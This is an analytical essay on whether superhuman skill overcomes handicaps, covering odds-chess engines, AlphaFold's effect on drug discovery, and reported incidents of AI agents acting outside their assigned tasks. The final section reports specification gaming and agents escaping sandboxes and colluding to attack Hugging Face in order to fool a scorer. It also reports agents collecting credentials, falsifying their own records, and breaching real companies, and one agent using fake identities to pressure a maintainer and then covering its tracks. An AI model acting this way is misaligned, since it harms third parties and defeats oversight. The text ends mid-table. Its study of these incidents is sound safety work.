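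One of the 2023 commenters wondered whether programmers could use databases of online games to build an engine that tricked and trapped weaker players. Leela Chess Zero volunteers soon built something close to that.

### Teaching an engine to expect mistakes

Leela's developers began with a setting called contempt, which makes Leela treat its opponent as weaker than itself. With this setting, Leela avoids exchanges and keeps positions complicated. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler writes that in odds chess, playing the best moves matters much less than keeping up the tension, and that the engine must often accept an even worse position to create winning chances.

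With contempt alone, Leela lost a knight-odds match 7–3 to the Czech grandmaster David Navara in March 2024. The Leela Chess Zero project reports that the engine's play got rapidly worse as more pieces were removed from its starting position, especially bishops, because the network seemed to treat the missing bishops as if they were still on the board.

The next step was to train networks specifically for odds. Kaufman, who helps run the project, describes the method in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*. The developers have an ordinary Leela network, or an earlier odds network, play with a piece missing against a network trained on human games to imitate people. They collect between 100,000 and 500,000 such games and continue training an existing strong network on them. Kolby McGowan, another developer, explains in the same discussion that the two sides never swap colours. The new network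 therefore learns to play well at odds with one colour and like a person with the other, and when it searches, it can look for moves that people are likely to miss.

This gives Leela an opponent model, a representation of how a particular kind of opponent tends to play and err. The effect was large. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports an unofficial match at knight odds in which Leela beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman with 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses. The best earlier result by any engine at that handicap and speed was Komodo Dragon's 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses over three matches against grandmasters.

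Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) gives a cleaner comparison, because Navara and Awonder Liang had almost identical ratings. In games with three minutes per player plus two seconds per move, Leela had scored 1.5 points out of 6 against Navara, and in December 2024 the new network scored 8 out of 10 against Liang. By the Elo formula, that is an improvement of about 430 points, though sixteen games are too few to make the figure precise.

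### Search-contempt

Leela's search still had a flaw. Ordinary search increasingly focuses on whichever reply looks best for the opponent. When Leela evaluates a trap, a short search may find only the natural reply that falls into it. A longer search finds the refutation, focuses on it and rejects the trap, even though a human opponent would probably miss the refutation.

Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, introduced an algorithm that prevents this. It works as follows:

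1. At positions where it is Leela's turn, the search proceeds as usual and favours the moves that turn out best.
2. At positions where it is the opponent's turn, the search also proceeds as usual until it has explored N continuations.
3. From then on it keeps the proportions fixed. If n(a) of the first N continuations began with the reply a, the search goes on choosing that reply with probability n(a)/N, however good or bad it proves to be.

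In a made-up case with N = 5, positions are scored from −1 to 1, like AlphaZero's estimates. The natural reply to a trap leaves Leela at 0.6, and the refutation leaves it at −0.9. If four of the first five continuations used the natural reply and one used the refutation, search-contempt values the trap at 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × (−0.9) = 0.30. Ordinary search would shift towards the refutation, so its value for the trap would fall towards −0.9. Search-contempt therefore lets Leela search its own moves for longer without assuming that the opponent searches as deeply.

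Joshi compared the two methods at queen odds against a fixed opponent:

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.43% | 36.76% |
| 800 | 35.25% | 57.81% |
| 20,000 | 25.40% | 81.73% |

With ordinary search, the extra computing helped Leela up to a point and then made it play worse. The developers had been capping the search at about 800 positions per move for queen odds, 10,000 for rook odds and 20,000 for knight odds. According to Joshi, beyond the cap Leela starts to play like the best engines in normal chess, which are weaker in odds games.

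I think this is the most informative result in odds chess, because it bears on whether returns to skill diminish. Search-contempt, which makes a better assumption about the opponent, kept improving with more search, whereas the results in the middle column stopped improving at 800 positions and then got worse. If one treats the win percentages as scores, search-contempt gained about 50 Elo points per doubling of the search between 100 and 800 positions, and about 44 per doubling after that. Each gain took twice as much computing as the last, but there was no sign of a ceiling over this range.

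The table also helps separate the two objections to titotal's experiment. Unfamiliar positions can't explain the difference between the table's last two columns, because that difference comes from how the search treats the opponent. In online games against people, search-contempt raised Leela's strength by about 150 points. But McGowan says that a long enough search still eventually refutes its own tricks and stops trying them.

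### The matches

A time control of 15+10 means each player gets fifteen minutes for the game plus ten seconds per move. This mainly limits the human, because Leela moves fast in all these matches.

| Date | Opponent | Handicap | Time control | Leela's points against the human's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Navara | Knight | several, all fast | 3–7 |
| 2024 | Lenderman | Knight | 15+10 | 15–3 |
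| December 2024 | Liang | Knight | several, all fast | 9.5–4.5 |
| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | Knight | 60+30 | 3.5–4.5 |
| November 2025 | 17 players in Jerusalem | Rook | 90+30 | 22–9 |
| March 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | Queen for knight | 3+1 | 14–20 |

Nakamura also played three matches, which Kaufman summarises in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. He drew at queen odds in bullet, the fastest form of chess, then lost 14–2 at knight odds and 9.5–4.5 at rook odds in blitz, where each side has only a few minutes.

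The Jerusalem event is the best test of these, because the players had ninety minutes each, met in person under conditions that ruled out cheating, and could win prize money for draws as well as wins. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 of the 31 games played at rook odds. The players' FIDE ratings ranged from 1900 to 2463 and averaged 2166. Leela's score of 22 out of 31 corresponds to an advantage of 155 rating points, or a performance rating of 2321. That is above the 2300 needed for the FIDE Master title, and Leela reached it on one or two home computers while playing up to twelve games at once. Many of the players were teenagers who were probably better than their ratings, so 2321 may be a slight underestimate.

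The challenge of March 2026 used a larger handicap and much less time. Leela started without its queen, and the opponent started without one knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first titled player with a Lichess blitz rating above 2500 to outscore Leela over 30 consecutive games. At first the limit was three minutes with no added time, and Leela scored over 86% against strong players in the first 300 games. The organisers then added one second per move. Several grandmasters still failed before Xiong, whose FIDE blitz rating is above 2700, won the prize with 20 points to 14. He had lost on his first day. The runner-up, the international master Felix Xie, scored 25–32, and nobody else scored much above 30%.

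Ratings from different sources can't be compared directly. In the same games, Leela's performance at 3+1 was about 2582 on FIDE's blitz scale, 2860 on Lichess's and 3036 on Chess.com's. Comparing a Lichess rating with a grandmaster's FIDE rating could therefore produce an error of almost 300 points.

Christopher Whittington, who has written chess programs since 1980, objected that the challenge's blitz results prove little because people overlook simple things at that speed. Kaufman (2026), in *Queen for Knight challenge*, largely concedes the point. He estimates that a strong grandmaster at 3+1 plays about as well as a 2200 player at 30+10, and that Leela's performance would fall by several hundred points in long games. He keeps to blitz partly because titled players won't play long games for a small prize, and partly because cheating is harder to detect in long games.

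Benjamin, a three-time American champion with a FIDE rating of 2473, provides the clearest evidence of how much time matters. Kaufman (2024), in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, gives his earlier record at knight odds and 10+3 as 1 win, 14 draws and 62 losses, a score of about 10%. With an hour per game he scored 56%. The difference is about 420 Elo points, though practice may have contributed. According to a Vietnamese news report, VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*, he won the first two games by locking the pawns into a symmetrical formation, a kind of position that engines have long handled badly. The match took place a month before Leela got search-contempt.

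For rook odds, the Leela Chess Zero project compares the slow Jerusalem games with 59 fast games, mostly at 3+2, against grandmasters in the world's top 50. Leela's performance rating was 2909 in the fast games and 2321 in the slow ones. More time therefore helped the human side by nearly 600 points, somewhat more than the usual 500 or so between blitz and classical chess.

### Sanders's prediction

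In *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, Sanders put AlphaZero's rating without its queen at about 1500. Nobody has tested AlphaZero this way, but other engines' results allow rough comparisons on the FIDE scale.

titotal's 90% implies that Stockfish without its queen was about 380 points weaker than he was, which puts it near 700. Benjamin scored 94% against Leela at queen odds and 10+3 by January 2025, which puts Leela about 480 points below him, near 2000. In blitz, Leela Chess Zero said at the end of 2025, a person needs to be close to an international master just to break even at queen odds, and it puts that level at about 2400.

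| Engine without its queen | Basis | Approximate FIDE strength |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Sanders's calculation | 1500 |
| Stockfish 14 | 10 games against titotal | 700 |
| Leela before search-contempt | Benjamin's score at 10+3 | 2000 |
| Leela in late 2025 | developers' estimate for blitz | 2400 |

The estimate of 1500 was therefore too high for an engine not designed for odds games and much too low for one that is. The prediction about who would win was more accurate. Benjamin beat Leela decisively at queen odds when he had ten minutes. If thinking time matters as much at queen odds as at rook odds, Leela would play at about 1800 in a long game, and a 2500 player would score about 98% against it. The prediction fails in blitz, where the same player could expect to score only about 64% against a 2400-rated engine.

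The error is probably in counting 200 Elo points for every pawn's worth of material. Leela Chess Zero finds that, for an engine trained to play at odds, each additional point of missing material lowers performance by only about 70 Elo points. Going from knight odds to queen odds, a difference of six points of material, would then reduce performance by about 420 Elo points, rather than the 1,200 implied by Sanders's figure. The first pawn in an otherwise equal game may well be worth 200 Elo points, but later losses matter less when the engine is already relying on its opponent to make mistakes.

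Almost all these figures come from people who build the engines and enjoy seeing them do well. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an independent analysis of games on Lichess, describes another bias. Players who start winning move on to a smaller handicap or stop, while those who keep losing find it interesting and carry on, and many copy Leela's fast pace. Records of casual games therefore make Leela look stronger than it is. This bias affects the prize events less.

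### How far this supports the objection from narrowness

Before 2024, someone judging from odds games could have underestimated superhuman skill by more than a thousand Elo points, concluding that it was worth less than a queen even against a weak amateur. Stockfish already calculated far better than any person, but it had no representation of the people it was playing. Once Leela had one, skill could offset a much larger handicap. This is good evidence for one part of the objection that narrow systems understate what skill can do, because adding something missing from their world models made the same kind of skill far more useful.

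Computers' results in blitz games without a queen also weaken Sanders's version of the argument from diminishing returns. He used the loss of a queen as an example of a disadvantage that superintelligence can't overcome, but a home computer can now overcome it in blitz against most tournament players. Anyone who proposes a similar limit for a general AI, based on systems that weren't built to work around that limit, will probably also underestimate what the AI can overcome.

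Even with the opponent model, there were limits to how much material Leela could make up for. In Jerusalem, every player who beat it at rook odds had an accuracy of at least 97%, while some players with 92% lost. Lichess computes accuracy by comparing a player's moves with Stockfish's. That is a demanding standard, but players met it in five of 31 games, and the winners did so by simplifying into endgames where Leela could no longer create complications. Extra time helped people everywhere, because most of Leela's wins depend on the opponent overlooking something.

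A skilled player also needs enough pieces to use that skill. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* had played perhaps fifteen ordinary games of chess, yet he beat Leela on about his tenth attempt when it played without its bishops and knights. He explained that after a few exchanges, Leela has so few possible moves that its opponent can check each one for danger. A side with only its king can't win, because a lone king can't give checkmate.

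The practical limit is unsettled. Kaufman's team expects odds play to keep improving faster than ordinary chess, mainly through better search. According to the independent analysis, there is probably a moderate amount of room for improvement. The analysis also suggests that an engine could study a particular opponent's past games and model that person's mistakes, whereas Leela so far models only people in general.

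### Where the board differs from the world

In a real conflict, unlike in chess, each side can hide its strength, which titotal thinks favours the more intelligent side. Commenters on *When do brains beat brawn in chess* also argued that a sensible hostile AI wouldn't start an open fight while the equivalent of a queen down, and would first cooperate, hide and gather resources. A chess player can't wait like this, because the game begins with the handicap in place and each player must move in turn.

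A chess player also cannot recruit the other side's pieces, and can gain new ones only by promotion, when a pawn crosses the whole board and becomes a queen or another piece. Outside chess, people can change sides and money can be invested to earn more, so a clever agent might eliminate a handicap that would be permanent in chess. The defenders could also add to their resources while they looked for the AI and, as Barak and Edelman point out, use AI of their own. Any of the players in Jerusalem would have won almost every game with an extra rook and Stockfish's advice.

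The handicap also differs in size, which may favour people. In titotal's scenario, the world's armies face an AI that still depends on people for electricity and computers. That is a far greater imbalance than 39 points of material against 30.

I would give the most weight to the difference in practice. Leela learned to exploit people from hundreds of thousands of training games against imitations of them, and its developers then adjusted it using the results of a million games against real people. It could lose any number of these games and keep playing. An AI trying to take power could learn a great deal about people from what they have written, and perhaps rehearse against simulations of them. But it couldn't fail at a few hundred thousand real attempts first, and its opponents would change their defences after any failure they noticed.

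## How far protein structure prediction has sped up drug discovery

A chess engine's moves decide the game directly, but a predicted protein structure is only one input to drug discovery, a long process that people run. Drug discovery can therefore show, as chess can't, how much a superhuman skill achieves when most of the work requires other skills.

Expectations differed from the start. Andrei Lupas, a biologist who helped assess AlphaFold in 2020, said it would change medicine, research, bioengineering and "everything". Chemistry World's *Why AlphaFold won't revolutionise drug discovery* praised the achievement but warned that harder problems than structure prediction remained.

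### From a target to an approved drug

Most drugs are small molecules that attach to a protein, called the target, and change what it does. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, the economists Hill and Stein (2026) divide the path to a drug into four steps and illustrate them with saquinavir, the first HIV drug to block an enzyme called protease.

1. Researchers choose a target by working out how a protein contributes to a disease, for example by disabling its gene. Experiments showed that HIV without a working protease was not infectious. A structure can suggest what a protein does, but it can't establish that blocking the protein will help a patient.
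2. They look for a molecule that binds to the target, then improve it. A structure helps most here, because software can screen molecules for a likely fit before anyone makes them, and chemists can see where to alter a promising one. Chemists designed the protease drugs around the shape of the enzyme's binding site.
3. They study, largely in animals, how the body absorbs and breaks down the molecule and whether it is poisonous. The target's structure is little help with this.
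4. They test the drug in people, and a regulator decides whether to approve it.

The whole path typically takes 10 to 15 years. Saquinavir took only six, because regulators created faster reviews during the AIDS epidemic.

Predicted protein structures can be good enough for screening molecules. Rockefeller University's *AI could accelerate drug discovery. But only if we can trust it* describes work on two targets in which predicted structures guided screening as well as experimental ones did.

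The fourth step is where most candidates fail. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* reproduces these figures from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA):

| Phase | People | Usual length | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: safety and dose | 20 to 100 | several months | about 70% |
| 2: first signs that it works | up to several hundred | several months to 2 years | about 33% |
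| 3: benefit and safety at scale | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 25% to 30% |

Multiplying the last column gives 6% or 7%, before the FDA's own review. Other estimates are higher. *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models* reports an industry analysis of 7,455 development programmes between 2006 and 2015, in which 9.6% of candidates entering trials could expect approval. Phase 2 had the lowest success rate, at 30.7%. *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018) used a larger sample of more than 21,000 compounds, and its overall figure was 13.8%, according to deepphenotype's *Sources & Evidence*. On any of these estimates, at least six in seven candidates fail after reaching human trials, and knowing the target's structure helps mostly before that stage.

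### What changed in the laboratories

Biologists took up AlphaFold quickly. In *AI in Science*, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) found nearly 41,000 papers linked directly to its core publications. About 68% of those papers used AlphaFold in their methods. They compared researchers who built on AlphaFold with others in structural biology, and with those who built on other recent advances in the field.

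AlphaFold's users submitted experimentally determined structures at a rate 45% to 49% higher than the baseline, and their structures were more novel. The difference in publications was smaller, at 2.5% for individual researchers and 5.1% for laboratories. Papers linked to AlphaFold were about twice as likely as the baseline to be cited in clinical articles, although researchers who used AlphaFold saw no such increase. Patents were 22.6% to 34.2% more likely to cite research that built on AlphaFold, but other recent advances had a similar effect.

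These are associations, and productive researchers may have been quicker to adopt a new tool. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched researchers on their earlier records to reduce this problem, but they accept that they can't rule it out. They also treat citing AlphaFold as a sign of using it, which probably overstates how much people relied on it. Innovation Growth Lab, which carried out the study, discloses that Google DeepMind supported it.

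Hill and Stein's results are another reason for caution about the 45%. They counted every protein structure that laboratories deposited in the main public database and found almost no change in the total after July 2021, when DeepMind released its first large set of predictions. If AlphaFold had made its many users 45% more productive, the total should have risen noticeably unless everyone else slowed down.

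It is more surprising that the total didn't fall, since determining one structure in a laboratory can cost $100,000 or more and AlphaFold's predictions are free. Hill and Stein suggest that some scientists may prefer to continue the work they trained for. But they also cite a comparison of about 100 proteins in which roughly 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold placed "very confidently" were meaningfully out of position. In addition, AlphaFold usually predicts a protein's default shape, while a drug designer may need the shape it takes with a particular molecule attached.

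Laboratories used the predictions to make experiments easier. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method of determining protein structures, researchers fire X-rays at a crystal of the protein and work out the structure from the resulting pattern. This is faster if they can start from a similar structure. Among projects on proteins with no similar structure in the database, just under half used this shortcut before AlphaFold's release, and the share then rose by 21 percentage points.

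Hill and Stein next looked at research that uses structures. Their method relies on the fact that AlphaFold gave biologists a lot of new information about some proteins and little about others. Of the roughly 570,000 proteins in a carefully curated database, only about 8% already had an experimental structure. If papers about the solved proteins changed by a factor a after the release, and papers about the unsolved ones by a factor b, the estimated effect is

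b/a − 1

Papers about previously unsolved proteins increased by an estimated 16% to 25% relative to papers about solved ones, depending on how papers about several proteins were counted, and by 35% to 40% by 2024. They also cited AlphaFold about 50% more often, which makes an unrelated cause less likely. Because the estimate is relative, it shows that attention shifted towards neglected proteins, but not that biologists did more research overall.

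AlphaFold has, for example, helped researchers study how sperm and egg cells join in zebrafish. Andrea Pauli's laboratory had found a protein on the egg essential for this, but didn't know how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold's predictions pointed to a sperm protein not previously known to play a role in reproduction, and the laboratory proposed that it formed a complex with two others. Further experiments supported the idea.

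Hill and Stein looked for a similar shift in drug research by counting published tests of whether small molecules bind to particular proteins. Such tests are part of the second step on the path to a drug. In the three years after the release, researchers didn't detectably redirect their testing towards the newly predicted proteins. The estimate is imprecise and leaves out the many tests that companies never publish, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

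One explanation is that biologists had already solved the structures of most useful targets. Hill and Stein doubt this, because approved drugs act on only about 15% of an estimated 4,500 proteins that drugs could affect. But that figure doesn't measure how many structures were known, since a protein can have a known structure and still have no drug. In a more direct estimate, one Cancer Research UK laboratory calculated that AlphaFold's public predictions had doubled the number of druggable proteins available to researchers (Cancer Research UK, 2026).

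Hill and Stein favor the explanation that companies need both a protein's structure and evidence that the protein matters in a disease before they start a drug project. For neglected proteins, this evidence is only now accumulating. If they are right, the increase in basic research will eventually lead to more drug research, but only as fast as researchers can do the experiments in between.

### AI-designed drugs in trials

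As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed by AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The closest candidate is zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug that the FDA is expected to decide on in early 2027. If it is approved, whether it is the first AI-discovered drug would still be disputed, because Nimbus, the company that discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation. There is no agreed standard for how much of the work AI must do for a drug to count as AI-discovered.

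AI seems to have shortened early drug discovery. According to Scientific Computing World's *Why the AI drug revolution hasn't delivered*, parts of it that once took years now take months. Later results are less impressive. Dubach, reviewing the trial record, reports that 80% to 90% of AI-designed drugs pass Phase 1, compared with 40% to 65% of others. The FDA's general figure is about 70%, so the advantage may be smaller. In Phase 2, about 40% pass whether or not AI designed them.

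This pattern makes sense if AI has become better at designing molecules that people can tolerate, but not at identifying which biological process to target. The result is still early. Santoro (2026) notes that 2026 is the first year a meaningful group of AI-designed drugs reaches Phase 3. He argues that finding molecules was never the expensive part of making a medicine, or the part that usually failed.

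Most of these drugs provide little evidence about AlphaFold in particular. The company most closely connected to AlphaFold is Isomorphic Labs, which Demis Hassabis founded within Google's parent company in 2021. Its software predicts shapes and also estimates how tightly a molecule will bind to its target. The company reports that the software is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest cases of proteins with molecules attached, those least like the training data, but nobody has independently replicated this.

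According to The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs* (2026), the company had not yet tested a drug in people but expected to start by the end of that year. On 17 November, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion of new investment, which brought the total it had raised to $7.7 billion, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). The company said in its announcement that it was still moving its first programmes "towards clinical trials".

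The lack of an approved drug is weak evidence about AlphaFold's eventual value. A project that began with the July 2021 release would, at the usual pace, produce an approved drug between 2031 and 2036. Even if AlphaFold had halved that time, the earliest approvals would only now be appearing. The lack of a shift in binding tests is more informative, because three years was long enough for some of those tests to be done.

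### One fast step in a slow process

Hudson (2026) argues in *Drug Discovery AI Has A Ground Truth Problem* that protein folding was never the bottleneck in drug development. Innovation Growth Lab describes AlphaFold as narrow AI that did address a bottleneck. Both can be right, because the lack of known protein structures held back structural biology much more than medicine.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a drug project takes 12 years, and determining the target's structure takes 5% of that, or 0.6 years. If the structure becomes available instantly, Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of

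1 / (1 − 0.05) ≈ 1.05

The project now takes 11.4 years. A program that predicted structures even faster would save nothing more, because that step already takes no time.

This could look like diminishing returns to skill, but it has a different cause. Suppose that someone later makes all the other steps ten times as fast:

| | Total with slow structures | Total with instant structures | Speed-up from instant structures |
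|---|---|---|---|
| Other steps at today's speed | 12 years | 11.4 years | 1.05 times |
| Other steps ten times as fast | 1.74 years | 1.14 years | 1.53 times |

The same skill saves 0.6 years in both rows, but it makes the project 5% faster in the first and about 53% faster in the second. A skill limited by a bottleneck may therefore become very valuable once other people or programs improve the remaining steps. When the skill itself has diminishing returns, as in chess near perfect play, extra skill stays almost worthless whatever happens elsewhere.

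The example also leaves out projects that would never have started without a predicted structure. If a protein's structure was too hard to determine by experiment and nobody would work on the protein without one, the prediction makes a new project possible. The percentage of time saved on an existing project doesn't measure that benefit. The growth in research on neglected proteins suggests this has happened in basic biology.

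The example also leaves out failure. Each candidate that enters trials has a 9.6% chance of approval, so a company needs to test about ten for each drug it gets approved. If better knowledge of disease doubled the share that pass Phase 2, and later success rates stayed the same, it would need only about five, even if trials took just as long. An AI system that could identify which targets matter might therefore be far more useful than one that predicts their shapes.

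### Whether a general AI would face the same delays

AlphaFold may have achieved so little in medicine because experiments, trials and regulation would slow any intelligence. Another possible explanation is that AlphaFold could do only one step of drug discovery, whereas a general AI agent could work on all of them.

The publication Transformer gives a good reason for the first reading. AlphaFold learned from a large collection of structures that laboratories had already solved, but no comparable collection exists for cancer. Much of the data needed comes from living things and can be collected only as fast as they age. Problems about single molecules suit AI best but are the furthest from the diseases people want to cure.

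Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is more optimistic, and speculated in an interview that trials might take one year once AI designs better drugs. In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Teslo calls this view common but flawed, and says a lack of intelligence is rarely the main barrier to progress.

Better drugs would make some trials smaller. The number of patients needed to detect a benefit falls with the square of its size, so a drug that works twice as well needs a quarter as many. Safety testing is harder to speed up this way. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000, a trial needs about 3,000 people, however well the drug works. To learn whether a drug prevents disability five years from now, researchers have to wait five years or find an earlier sign that reliably predicts the result.

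A general AI could do much more than AlphaFold. It could look for evidence that a protein causes a disease, choose the experiment most likely to settle the question, and perhaps find early signs that would let a trial finish sooner. But if trials took six of the 12 years in the invented project, making everything else instant would only halve the total time. The AI would probably contribute more by keeping bad drug candidates out of trials.

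Some of the delay also comes from rules that people can change. Saquinavir reached patients in about half the usual time because regulators treated AIDS as an emergency, a speedup that required no advance in biology. An AI that was good at persuasion or organisation might therefore shorten the process in ways a structure predictor could not, although it would need regulators to cooperate.

The comparison is even weaker when the aim is power instead of medicine. A trial shows what a drug does and gives the regulator grounds to allow its sale. An agent that ignored the law would not need permission, but it would know no more than anyone else about how an untested substance affects people, and would have to experiment to find out. This would slow any plan that depended on new biology.

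Hacking, persuasion and business strategy are on Carlsmith's list of skills that bring power, and none requires a clinical trial. An attempt to break into a computer succeeds or fails within minutes or days, so an agent could learn from many attempts in the time it takes to recruit patients for one study. These activities have other bottlenecks, such as the time people take to trust a stranger or sign a contract, but AlphaFold's record doesn't show how long those would delay a capable agent.

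AlphaFold is good evidence against expecting a large advance in one skill to transform a whole field within a few years. It can't show what would happen if the same system improved every step, because it improved only one. Phase 2 results over the next several years will be better evidence, at least for medicine. If AI systems help choose the targets as well as the molecules, and their drugs still fail in Phase 2 at the usual rate, that will support the view that greater intelligence helps little at the stage where most drugs fail. A much higher success rate would suggest that the earlier systems were too narrow.

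## What general AI agents have done outside their assigned tasks

In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, Bondarenko and colleagues (2025) told language models to win against a chess engine, and some of the models tampered with the game instead of outplaying the engine. The models could do this because they controlled a computer. A chess engine such as AlphaZero cannot cheat, even when it is losing, because it can only output legal chess moves.

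Agents built on language models are the closest systems so far to general AI. They can pursue a goal over many steps and draw on a great deal of information about people and organisations, and developers connect them to computers and often to the internet. So they have, at least in part, the goals, world model and ability to affect the outside world that narrow systems lacked. If those properties matter as much as the objection from narrowness implies, these agents should behave differently from chess engines.

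### Unintended routes to a goal

Specification gaming means meeting the literal terms of a goal in a way that the person who set it didn't intend. It is older than general AI. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a game-playing program from about ten years earlier that learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing a boat race. That program could affect only its game, so it exploited the game's rules, whereas a general agent can look for a shortcut in anything its computer can reach.

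*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found specification gaming in a wide variety of models from all the leading AI companies. Training models to reason by reinforcement learning increased it substantially, and so did letting them reason for longer. Standard precautions did not eliminate it. On most of the test tasks, at least one model rarely did it, so it isn't inevitable. The researchers had no access to the companies' training, so they couldn't tell whether the models were repeating tricks that training had rewarded or whether learning to reason produces the tendency more generally.

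Longer reasoning affects general agents differently from narrow systems. Extra thinking time only helps a chess engine find better chess moves, but it can help a general agent find a way around its task as well as do it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring several models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, virtual computers meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another. It left off many of the safeguards it uses in its products.

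The isolation failed. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents had discovered a way to communicate (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

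The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. It found that the only customer content they had accessed was five datasets, apparently related to hacking tests. Agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

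METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Many had impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the attack. Most of the agents already had the right answer, because they had worked out how the test generated its answers. But they had read a published description of ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how they had got the answer. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the attack gained them nothing.

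Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group. These agents could reach passwords and another company's servers, which makes this a much clearer example of instrumental convergence than OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, where the agents had only blocks and ramps.

Cooperation made the agents more capable. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. In METR's random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point received work from it, directly or through other agents. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others.

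The group was neither unified nor well organised, however. Agents ignored requests to pause and blocked one another's work. Some refused to take part after reading the messages, and a few took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure, but went ahead when another agent told it to.

OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know how significant this was. They closed the routes they knew about, and by 8 July the agents had found new ones. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm.

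OpenAI says its system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach if it had been running on these tests. It also found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with the software and instructions used in ChatGPT. Both suggest that the attack was avoidable, though OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion.

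METR's account is more independent but incomplete. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope of the investigation and could redact non-public information. The records were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents under investigation only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, although they tried to falsify the records of their own actions.

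### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in 6 of 141,006 test runs, a version of its Claude model gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to a total of three organisations.

Anthropic had told these models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the internet open, so the models didn't have to break out of anything to reach it. When they came across real companies, they mostly treated them as part of the exercise. They got into the companies' systems through basic weaknesses, such as poor passwords.

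The three models involved behaved differently once there were signs that a target was real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised this in all four of its runs and continued. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.
- Claude Mythos 5 noted that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. It published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems.
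- The newest, an internal research model, concluded that its target was real and stopped.

Anthropic cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison, so they can't establish that newer models behave better.

Mythos 5 once needed a phone number to open an account. It tried several ways of getting money to pay for one, and when they all failed, it found a way to manage without. Money would have helped it as more computers would help a chess engine, but Mythos 5, unlike the engine, could represent that fact and act on it.

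Anthropic saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and it considers the breaches closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That seems fair for the runs in which a model mistook the real world for a simulation, but it is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which had worked out that it was attacking a real company.

### Tests with the internet open on purpose

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking challenge 122 times in July 2026, using seven models. It gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions that the models directed at real people and organisations in 10 of the runs.

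In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, then invented several online identities to pressure one of them into accepting the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI's security staff had meanwhile noticed unusual traffic and stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

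Participants in the persuasion experiments described earlier were asked to change their opinion or give up part of a £1 bonus. Here an AI tried to get someone to do something they had good reason to refuse, and it failed. This was only one attempt, and AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

AISI's mistakes contributed. Some of the instructions wrongly led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the intended limits. But the agent also acted this way in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI can't say for certain when the agent understood it was dealing with real people.

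The three disclosures from the summer differ greatly in how often agents crossed the line:

| Tester | Internet access | How many crossed the line |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Blocked, but agents got past the block | About 700 agents out of tens of thousands |
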